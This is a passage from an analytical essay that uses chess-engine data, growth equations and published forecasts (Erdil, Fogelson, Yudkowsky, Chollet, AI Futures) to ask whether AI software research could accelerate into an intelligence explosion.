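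Now suppose that the software does the research itself on a fixed stock of computers c. Twice the efficiency then provides twice the research effort, so I = cA, and the equation becomes

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, that factor is 0.87, so infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. Some physical limit would stop this in practice, but the equation doesn't include one. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

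### Estimates for chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish's Elo gains between 2013 and 2024 to measure its efficiency, and the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest to measure research effort. This count includes tests of rejected changes, which are part of the effort of finding good ones. Their model allows for sudden jumps because an ordinary random walk would be very unlikely to produce the one in 2020. The best fit was β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15.

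A value of 1 is only 1.2 standard errors above the estimate, so the data don't rule it out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against accelerating progress. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it implies only a mild slowdown. If Stockfish could do its own research as in the equation, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. The time per doubling would double only after about twelve doublings, when efficiency had risen roughly 4,000-fold.

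Dividing the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by that of the number of tests (23%) gives a very different value of r, 2.4, but this assumes that both had settled into steady growth. In the fitted model they hadn't, and if tests kept growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19%.

For other software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined this rate with a broad prior distribution for the parameters and measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in each field.

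| Field | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Epoch AI's summary says that none of these medians is significantly above 1, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. There is little reason to trust that interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty in how Erdil and colleagues estimated software progress. Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT solving, and Erdil and colleagues inferred from this that software efficiency doubled every two years, the traditional pace for hardware.

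The figure for linear programming depends just as much on the choice of problem. It uses the ninefold speed-up from better algorithms that Koch and colleagues found for linear programs. They found a 50-fold speed-up for integer programs. With the same growth in research effort, dividing the growth rate of that speed-up by the growth rate of effort would give about 2.7 instead of 1.5.

Forecasters of AI progress have adopted similar values. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses about 1.25 for software, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

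### What could move the estimates

The chess estimate depends on how Elo points are converted into computing. Erdil and colleagues assume that a gain of D points corresponds to an efficiency increase by a factor of e^(D/143), so each doubling of efficiency adds 99 points. The constant agrees with the Stockfish project's measurements of small speed-ups, up to 16%, in one-minute games. Applying it to many doublings assumes that each adds the same number of points, but the time-odds matches contradict this.

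If a doubling of computing is worth fewer points, the same Elo gain represents a larger saving in computing, and r rises in proportion. At 82 points per doubling, the estimate of r would be exactly 1. Direct comparisons show that converting Elo gains into computing savings can give too high or too low a figure. The 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13 would convert to a factor of 82, but Hippke measured 32. Version 17 leads version 14 by 165 points in ten-second games from unbalanced openings, which would convert to a factor of 3.2, but the measured factor is about 6. Correcting both errors would make early progress look slower and recent progress faster, which would tend to lower β and raise r.

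The number of tests is also only one way to count effort. As developers look for smaller gains, each test needs more games, so the computing spent on testing may have grown faster than the number of tests, which would lower r. The count also omits other people's work. Version 18's networks, for example, learned from over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, whose volunteers did much of the work outside Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one when a field is young.

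It is also uncertain whether effort caused the progress. Developers may run more tests when an idea looks promising, as the neural network did in 2020. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between tests and progress (p = 0.004), but they could not correct for this. For productivity in the whole American economy, they estimate r at about 0.25 but could not show that the usual measure of research effort has any effect.

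Experiments may matter as much as ideas. Suppose research effort is I = K^p · L^(1−p), where K is computing for experiments and L is the work of researchers. If software takes over the researchers' work while K stays fixed, only L grows with A, and progress accelerates only if r · (1 − p) is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts p at about two thirds for AI research, according to an automatic summary on the EA Forum. In that case r would have to exceed 3, and only the estimate for SAT solvers, which is doubtful, is that high.

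If the chess engine Stockfish needed half the computing to find the same move, Fishtest still couldn't run twice as many tests, because the games would still last 10 seconds or a minute per side. Developers could shorten the games to keep the quality of play constant, but then they would be tuning the engine for less thinking time than its users give it.

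## Whether a game with a ceiling is a fair model of research

One objection to using chess as a guide to research is that a player can't do better than win. Once an engine gets the best possible result in every game, more strength can't improve its results, so they have to flatten as play improves. The value of a discovery has no fixed maximum, and it can be worth almost nothing or a great deal. Other people can also use a discovery again and again, which isn't true of a won game.

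The objection is correct about game results, but it compares a single game with research as a whole. Many individual research tasks also have a ceiling, since nobody can do more than prove a theorem. The supply of problems and the value of the answers, however, have no obvious maximum. In chess, the closest thing to a discovery is therefore an improvement to an engine, not a win. When a Stockfish developer finds a better way to shorten the search, every copy of the new version can use it in every game.

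### Three ceilings

The most familiar ceiling is the maximum score. An engine reaches it against weak opponents long before it plays perfectly, but testers can avoid it by choosing stronger opponents.

Perfect play sets a ceiling on strength. Jones's best Hex networks reached it on boards of up to 9×9 cells, and more training could not have improved them. Some research problems have a similar limit. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 19 million, so a better method of this kind could save less than 3% of them. But researchers can sometimes change the problem. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of machine intelligence, that a program can sort numbers without comparing them in pairs, in time roughly proportional to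 the length of the list.

Chance and missing information put a ceiling on how much skill can add. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and skill decides the rest. A perfect player scores only 0.75 against a hopeless one, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. Chess and Go have no such ceiling, because they involve no chance and both players see the whole board. Weather forecasting does have one, because nobody can measure the state of the whole atmosphere exactly.

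A flat curve alone doesn't show whether the ceiling comes from the score or from chance. If it comes from the score, harder opponents or problems will reveal further gains in skill, but if it comes from chance, only better information will help.

### Meek and mighty metrics

In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues studied what ceilings mean for competition between AI developers. They compared a developer that spends more on computing every year with one whose budget stays fixed. The smaller developer still improves, because both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. In earlier work, the same group at MIT had concluded that the smaller developer eventually almost catches up. According to a summary of that work by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), a larger budget buys only a narrow advantage past a certain point. The new paper shows that the earlier conclusion depends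 on how one measures performance.

Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective compute C, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing. P is smooth and never falls. Both developers start at C₀. Each year the smaller one's effective compute grows by a factor a and the larger one's by a factor b, with b > a > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call the metric P "meek" if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t → ∞

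for every choice of a, b and C₀. If the gap does not vanish, the metric is "mighty".

Every bounded metric is meek. To prove this, let M be the lowest value that P never exceeds, and take a small margin, such as 0.01. Some amount of compute must bring P within 0.01 of M, because otherwise M − 0.01 would be a lower ceiling. Both developers eventually pass that amount, although the smaller one takes longer. From then on, both score between M − 0.01 and M, so they differ by at most 0.01. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the gap shrinks to zero.

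Unbounded metrics can be of either kind. If P = log C, the gap is t · log(b/a), which keeps growing. If P = log log C, the gap approaches log(log b / log a), which is constant. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this is the boundary. An unbounded metric is meek exactly when

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞,

provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The reason is that the gap is roughly this slope times log(log b / log a), so it disappears only if the slope does.

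Growth at the boundary is extremely slow, because log log C increases by the same amount each time compute is squared, for example from 10¹³ to 10²⁶ operations. A rating that gains a fixed number of points per doubling of compute grows much faster, so logarithmic returns are strong by this standard for as long as they last.

### The same improvement in different units

Fogelson and colleagues classify win rates as "meek" and Bradley-Terry strength as "mighty", even though both can describe the same games. The table shows how far the two measures can diverge, using the historical chess slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and assuming no draws. The growth rates are those Fogelson and colleagues use for language models, a factor of 3.8 a year for the smaller developer and 11.4 for the larger. Both programs start equal in strength to an opponent that never improves.

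| Years | Smaller developer's score against the fixed opponent | Larger developer's score against it | Elo gap between the two | Larger developer's score against the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.950 | 231 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 577 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 1,155 | 0.999 |

After ten years, someone who only wants to beat the fixed opponent has no reason to pay for the stronger program, but someone who has to play against that program loses almost every game. The score between these two players is also bounded, but it doesn't converge to 0.5. The theorem doesn't apply to this score because the score depends on both players' compute. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their framework for contests where only ranking matters, such as a contract that goes to the best model.

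Fogelson and colleagues also suggest that in a game without draws, a player's strength against a fixed opponent could rise without limit. The formula allows this, but most real opponents would impose a limit. If the opponent has even one chance in a million of playing flawlessly from a winning position, nobody can get better odds than a million to one in that position. Fogelson and colleagues themselves cite the plateau in Jones's ratings as a case where Elo was meek. Strength in a finite game is therefore mighty only in practice, while players are still far from perfect play.

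Outside games, a bounded and an unbounded measure can also describe the same skill. Suppose a system fails at each step of a task with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If ε falls from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate per step rises by less than one percentage point, but the length of that longest task rises from about 69 steps to about 690. A system that notices and repairs its own errors could complete longer tasks.

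Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to the tests run by METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI models can finish by how many hours they take a skilled human. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leading model's task length double every seven months. With their constants, after four years the leading model succeeds at one-hour tasks 89% of the time, and the smaller developer's model 56%. After ten years, both succeed more than 97% of the time. But the longest tasks the leading model can complete half the time are by then about 14,000 hours long, compared with 67 hours for the smaller developer's model.

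These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast. They also show that the larger developer can keep an advantage on a meek metric for a long time, since the gap on one-hour tasks grows to about 34 percentage points before it shrinks.

An engineer who checks a program's work every few hours mainly needs it to be reliable over those hours, and will eventually notice little difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over an entire project will keep noticing the difference. The same choice of scale arises with the logarithmic fits for protein folding and oil drilling, which used bounded ones. A drilling success rate can't exceed 100%, although the oil found could be worth any amount.

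### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that chance puts a low ceiling on the value of intelligence in much of life. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, as it has in chess. But they think its advantage shrinks as plans get longer, because small uncertainties grow until even the best forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

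Weather forecasting is one of their examples, and the length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision. If small errors double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week, because a factor of ten is a little more than three doublings.

Barak and Edelman support their claim about leadership with the cognitive test scores of Swedish army recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

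This is weak evidence. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* pointed out that if leaders also need other qualities, selecting for those qualities lowers their average test score, even if more intelligence helps at every level. In the same Swedish data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. That may be because intelligence helps a company grow, or because large companies select for it.

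In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected to the argument from chaos. She argued that it applies to systems that stay within a limited range and eventually lose all trace of their starting point, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any limit. Barak replied that a simple model captures most of the predictable part of such trends, and that the rest is noise in the long run.

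Barak's reply concerns prediction, but people also act on the systems they study. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A driver doesn't need to predict every gust of wind to stay on the road, because steering corrects the errors. Better control can therefore help a lot where better prediction is impossible. But someone who can correct course often has less need for the elaborate long-term plans that Barak and Edelman doubt.

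Another participant in the Alignment Forum discussion suggests that extra intelligence helps most with problems of intermediate difficulty. Two forecasters of different ability both do well on easy questions and badly on nearly unpredictable ones. Likewise, extra strength in a game changes the score most when the players are evenly matched.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long plans, much of research falls outside their argument. They count a scientific paper as short-term work, because others can judge it on its own merits, and they expect AI to surpass people in at least some parts of scientific discovery. A reader of their blog objected that science needs long plans too. Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it was not at all obvious that the plan would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If the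 objection is right, extra intelligence may help less with choosing a research programme than with carrying it out.

### When small advantages are enough

The writer Ramez Naam makes a different argument for small returns, which is that many problems become so much harder as they grow that a far more powerful AI could solve only slightly larger ones. In an essay responding to this argument, Gwern accepts that returns diminish in this sense but denies that the consequences must be small. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with profit margins of only a few percent can gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes.

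One of his examples is a match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the engine Komodo. From their ratings, he estimates that Komodo would win 94% of games and therefore about 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation leaves out draws and compares ratings from different pools, so the figures are unreliable, but longer matches do favor the stronger player. A player who wins 55% of games without draws would win 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Even if 98% of games are drawn, a player who wins the other 2% would win about 87% of 100-game matches.

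The best possible result in a match is still a win. Adding games makes a slightly stronger player more likely to win the match, but the result then reaches its ceiling at a lower level of skill.

Compounding can avoid this ceiling, because the gains from one success help produce the next. An investor who earns one percentage point more each year ends up with about a third more money after 30 years. Gwern also describes scientific output as a product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If five factors each improve by 20%, the product rises by a factor of about 2.5. Improving only one factor by 20% raises the product by 20%, so this argument works best for a machine that surpasses people in many ways at once.

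Human evolution is Gwern's largest example. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and he thinks each added neuron brought less than the one before, yet people still reached the moon. Barak and Edelman attribute much of that kind of success to shared knowledge. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was cleverer.

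A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion replied that this history shows only how much people of roughly constant intelligence gain from better tools and knowledge. It can't show what a much more intelligent mind would do with the same tools. Chess provides data on skill far above the human level, but past wins don't make the next game easier.

### Known rules and cheap feedback

A chess program can compute exactly what each move does to the board, and it can undo any move. Mind Matters (2021) quotes Domingos, another computer scientist, calling games "a very, very unusual thing", and adds that chess and Go players can see all the pieces on both sides. A biologist can't undo an experiment and has to work out the rules as part of the research.

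Barak and Edelman explain why this matters when a program learns from a reward that comes only at the end. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the program gets through 100 actions in 37% of attempts, but through 1,000 in only about one attempt in 23,000. Because their rules are known, games are too optimistic a guide to research, except in parts of mathematics and programming where the computer can also check each step.

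Games are also too optimistic a model of research because their feedback is faster and clearer. A fast game between engines ends within a minute or so and nobody disputes the result, while a drug trial can take years and still be ambiguous. Research on AI itself lies in between. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that some algorithms improve a model as much as 10 to 50 times more compute would, but only in large training runs. Three other improvements that also work at small scale were together equivalent to about 3.5 times more compute.

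A reply in the LessWrong thread *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that researchers can recognise good ideas without the expense of large runs. It says they found the three largest advances in the study, including the transformer (the network design behind most language models), in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern AI chip. Today's largest training runs use about ten million times as much computing. However, it is easier to see in hindsight which small results would hold up at a larger scale.

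### Opponents, choice of problem and thresholds

A chess engine has to keep improving to hold its score against rivals that also improve. A protein's structure, by contrast, doesn't get harder to find when chemists get better computers, and no opponent searches for a scientist's blind spots the way the attacking program searched for KataGo's. In this respect games are too pessimistic a guide to research, at least when researchers aren't competing to be first. The remaining problems do get harder, though, because people tend to solve the easy ones first. Games are a closer model of computer security, where attackers and defenders both improve.

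Researchers can also choose their problems, whereas a chess player has to play the position on the board. A chess player who scored 6% would be losing badly, but OpenAI's model produced claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it tried, and that came to more than 200 results. A research system can leave the other problems for later or replace them with easier questions that are just as useful. This is another way in which games are too pessimistic a model of research, unless the problems that a system can solve are the ones that matter least.

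Game ratings rise smoothly because a program meets positions of every difficulty, and each improvement helps with a few more of them. A single research goal can instead stay out of reach until someone finds the right method, as with the pigeonhole formulas that ordinary SAT solvers can't handle at large sizes. A curve from chess therefore overestimates progress before that point, when ten times the effort may bring nothing, and underestimates the effect of the improvement that finally makes the goal reachable. Across many problems that become solvable at different points, these jumps average out, so games are a better guide to a field's total output than to any particular breakthrough.

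A threshold can also act as a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability, may do most of their harm once a model reaches a fixed level. Further improvement then matters much less, and developers with small budgets eventually reach the same level. If the harm instead depends on how many targets someone can attack, or how quickly, there may be no such ceiling, and the largest developers could keep their lead.

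## What logarithmic returns would mean for AI systems that do research

Making a chess engine play better doesn't make it better at designing chess engines, but each improvement to the software of an AI system that does AI research could also make it a better researcher. Whether this loop would speed up depends partly on how research ability turns into better software, so the logarithmic returns in chess, which doubters often cite, don't settle the question on their own.

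### The same logarithm in three growth equations

Let A be the efficiency of the software, and let research ability be its natural logarithm, ln A. Each tenfold increase in efficiency then adds the same amount to ability, as each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed number of points to a chess rating. A′ is the rate at which efficiency grows, and k is a constant.

Suppose ability determines the absolute gain per year:

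A′ = k ln A.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made this assumption in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. He showed that chess ratings had risen linearly for over 30 years while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially, and asked what would follow if designing better machines were like chess. In his equation, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linear.

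Now suppose that ability determines the percentage gain:

A′ = kA ln A.

Dividing by A shows that ln A grows at a rate proportional to itself, so ln A grows exponentially and A doubly exponentially.

Improvements may also get harder to find as the software gets better. If difficulty rises as A^b, the equation becomes

A′ = kA^(1−b) ln A.

Each case in the table starts at A = 10 with a growth rate of 23% a year, which requires k = 1, 0.1 and 0.32 respectively. The last column uses b = 0.5, close to the 0.476 that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish.

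| Years | Ability sets the absolute gain | Ability sets the percentage gain | Percentage gain with rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 41 | 523 | 72 |
| 20 | 82 | 24 million | 266 |
| 30 | 129 | about 10²⁰ | 671 |
| Growth rate in year 30 | 4% | 460% | 8% |

All three columns assume logarithmic returns to research ability, yet after 30 years they differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁸. Doubly exponential growth would reach physical limits long before then, so only the early years of that column are of interest.

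Growth can speed up at first even as difficulty rises. The growth rate in the last equation, kA^(−b) ln A, rises until ln A reaches 1/b and then falls. With b = 0.5, the peak is at A = 7.4, so the growth rate is already falling at the start of the table. With b = 0.1, the peak is at about A = 22,000, and the growth rate would rise from 23% to 46% a year over about two decades before it began to fall.

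Where zero ability is set matters too. Writing ability as ln A implies that software with A = 1 has no research ability, but nobody knows where that point lies, and chess ratings have no natural zero either. If present software had A = 10¹⁰ instead of A = 10, a tenfold improvement would raise its ability by only 10%. A growth rate of 23% would become 25%, and it would take years to tell doubly exponential growth from ordinary exponential growth.

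### Telling the equations apart

If staff and computing were held constant, we could tell which equation applies from how the growth rate changes. A growth rate of 23% at an efficiency of 10 would fall to about 5% at an efficiency of 100 if ability sets the absolute gain, and rise to 46% if ability sets the percentage gain. With rising difficulty and b = 0.5, it would fall to 15%. In practice, AI companies keep adding staff and computing, which also speeds up progress.

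Experiments could separate the effect of a system's ability from the effect of rising difficulty. Researchers could measure the effect of ability by giving AI systems of different ability the same program to improve. They could then test for rising difficulty by giving one system successively better versions of the program. If its percentage gains stayed the same, difficulty would not be rising. If its percentage gains shrank in inverse proportion to the program's efficiency, its absolute gains would be constant.

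Stockfish's record is evidence against constant absolute gains, at least in chess. By Hippke's measurements, its efficiency rose from 1 to 32 between 2013 and 2021, or about 4 units a year. The Stockfish project's fast games imply at least another sixfold increase by 2024, or about 45 units a year. The yearly gain was about eleven times as large, while the number of tests, at 23% growth a year, would have risen only three- to fourfold between the midpoints of the two periods. The two measurements used different conditions, but the gap is wide, and there is no reason to think the human developers had become several times more able.

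Another problem is the scale used to measure ability. Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that exponentiated ratings predict exactly the same results, but called Elo the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it and divide players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to classify players by Elo, but it leaves open whether a researcher 200 points higher on a similar scale would make discoveries a fixed amount faster or a fixed percentage faster.

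Measures of AI systems have the same ambiguity. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and colleagues, which found that a single capability score inferred from many benchmarks rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares a similar index from Epoch AI, on which progress looks linear, with METR's measure of task length, on which it looks exponential. If capability were proportional to task length, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Neither measure shows how much faster a more capable model would do research.

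### Yudkowsky on chess and evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats the question as one about returns on investment. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron produces k new ones on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

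He includes an argument for an "intelligence fizzle", in which k stays below 1 because most search problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. A system that puts work w into improving itself then gets a return of log(w). If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the returns soon stop growing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915.

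The sequence stops growing because each round adds only the latest return to the original 1,000 and discards the earlier ones. If the system kept every return, it would reach about 9,400 after a thousand rounds, which is Felten's nearly linear growth. So even the fizzle depends on how gains accumulate, as well as on logarithmic returns.

Yudkowsky rejects the fizzle mainly because of human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million, so the later step did not take ten times as long. Human brains are also about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and use a fifth of the body's energy. If better thinking had stopped bringing benefits, he argues, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew.

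This is reasonable evidence that each step in intelligence did not require exponentially more brain tissue, but much weaker evidence about self-improvement. Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence almost certainly intensified, which could make the later step look easier than it was. Evolution also selects for survival and reproduction, not research. And early humans did not redesign their own brains, so the fossils can't show how quickly improvements become harder to find when minds redesign themselves.

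Yudkowsky writes that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern one, and Hippke's later tests support this. He also cites Kasparov's win against the World. He estimates that about 5,000 voters on a typical move had some ten thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov. He concludes that people combine their thinking badly, whereas AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another. He later conceded that Kasparov's access to his opponents' forum substantially weakens the evidence from this game.

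Yudkowsky also argues that a machine may need much less computing than a brain appears to use. He points to Deep Rybka 3, which played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, while a crude count of the brain's activity gives about 10¹⁶. Chess therefore supports his view that algorithms matter and that people are inefficient at a task they did not evolve for. But his k depends on how much faster a stronger researcher improves its successor, and none of these examples measures that.

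### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he says that none of the billions of people who have lived has, working alone, designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he concludes that a single human brain can't do it.

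Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but his 2013 paper had already pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence from random mutations, without any foresight. A process can therefore produce something far more intelligent than itself, given enough trials. Chollet's observation also concerns one person in one lifetime, whereas a company could run many copies of an AI system, and each could start from everything the others had learned.

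Chollet's other arguments apply better to copies of an AI system. Crivello lists them in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*: intelligence depends on its surroundings, most human intelligence is stored in civilization rather than in brains, and at present the environment limits people more than their brains do. If this is right, a more able researcher would still have to wait for instruments, data and other people. Research ability could then double while progress sped up much less.

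How much faster thinking would help depends on the field. Yudkowsky notes that particle physicists and astronomers already compete for time on their equipment, so thinking twice as fast would help them little, while mathematicians need almost nothing except time to think. He also suggests that a laboratory that closes at night is limited more by its researchers than by its instruments, because otherwise it would keep the instruments running. AI companies run their chips day and night, so by this reasoning computing at least partly limits them.

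Chollet also argued that computers had become only slightly more useful over decades of exponential growth in their power. Felten similarly wrote that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not made people ten billion times happier. Both comparisons concern the value of computing to its users. A system that improves AI software could speed up its own next improvement without making anyone happier, so the comparisons provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

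### Research taste above the best human

Forecasters have to quantify the value of a better researcher, including one better than any person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most explicit attempt. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes its model, which separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, once AI systems do all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because computing for experiments is limited. The speed of progress then depends mainly on how much researchers learn from each experiment.

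The model sets the taste of a median researcher at 1. It gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.7, meaning that this person gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. It then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so a researcher s standard deviations above the median has

taste = 3.7^(s/3.1).

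An AI system's skill, s, rises by a fixed amount each time its effective compute doubles, so the model already assumes logarithmic returns in skill. It then exponentiates s to get taste, just as one converts an Elo rating into Bradley-Terry strength, which makes taste a power law in effective compute. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and the difficulty of further progress rises as the power β of software efficiency, A, then the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(m−β). With computing for experiments held fixed, better taste alone speeds up progress whenever m is larger than β, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity".

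Little evidence supports these values above the human range. The group says only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In a survey with 12 responses, taste rose by about the same factor per standard deviation near the top as over the whole upper half, which supports the exponential shape among people. Even if those answers are right, they don't extend beyond the best human. The model includes a limit on taste, so its growth is slightly slower than exponential in practice.

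The assumption matters most at the milestone the group calls a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above a project's best human as that person is above the median. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the milestone is at 9.3. The table compares the exponential rule, without the limit, with a version in which taste rises linearly beyond the best human, at the slope the exponential has at that point.

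| Standard deviations above the median | Taste, exponential | Taste, straight line above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (best human) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 9.3 (superintelligent researcher) | 51 | 13 |

If taste follows the straight line, the superintelligent researcher is still 3.6 times as good as the best human, but taste no longer grows by a constant percentage. If m is 1.5 times β at the level of the best human, progress stops accelerating only 1.2 standard deviations above that level. For progress to keep accelerating until the milestone, m would have to start at 3.6 times β.

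### If taste flattens as chess does

Results from chess engines suggest that returns can also flatten in a different way, on the scale of skill itself. Komodo 9.3 gained 144 rating points from the first doubling of its thinking time and 51 from the eighth, so each gain was on average about 14% smaller than the one before. If an AI system's gains in standard deviations shrank at that rate, so would m. Starting from 1.5 times β, m would fall below β after fewer than three doublings of effective compute. All doublings after the first would together add only about six times as much as the first.

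The steady rise of chess ratings over six decades includes the gains from better programs, so it does not show that returns to computing follow a straight line. The AI Futures model defines effective compute as the training compute that present methods would need to match a newer system, so better methods already count as extra compute. The closer comparison is therefore a single engine, whose gains shrink as it is given more computing.

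However, Komodo used its extra compute for search rather than training, and draws hide part of the improvement in strong engines. Jones, and separately Neumann and Gros, increased training compute in games where draws don't hide improvement or where play was far from perfect. Ratings rose by a constant amount per doubling of compute over a wide range. A fixed method can therefore have constant returns per doubling for a long time, and we can't tell from games where gains in research taste would start to level off.

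The published results set bounds on how far flattening could move the forecast. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. A taste-only singularity is possible in 38% of his simulations. If flattening prevented the singularity in all of these simulations and delayed superintelligence past three years in each, the 43% could fall to as little as 5%. If taste flattened only above the level of superintelligence, the forecast would not change.

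Even without a taste-only singularity, many simulations reach superintelligence quickly because computing and other inputs keep growing. Lifland's estimates are higher than the model's, at 30% within a year and 60% within three. He raises them partly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. His overall forecast therefore depends less on taste than the model's does. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusts the model's estimate of how fast this final stage will go less than its estimate of when coding will be automated.

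### Evidence from September 2026

Two assessments from September 2026 found no strong feedback from AI into AI research so far. Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough", and Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

These findings count against claims that an explosion is already under way, but they can't show which growth equation applies. In the doubly exponential example, the growth rate takes seven years to double. In the example with b = 0.1, it peaks at only twice its initial value. Someone looking for a twofold acceleration would find none for years in either case. Repeated measurements of smaller changes would be more informative, because they could show whether the speed-up itself is growing or shrinking.

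AI could also contribute a lot to research while speeding it up only a little overall. Suppose computing for experiments accounts for two thirds of research effort and researchers' work for one third, as in the estimate for AI research discussed earlier. If AI doubled researchers' effective work while computing stayed the same, total effort would rise by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Doubling total effort would take eight times as much effective work from researchers.
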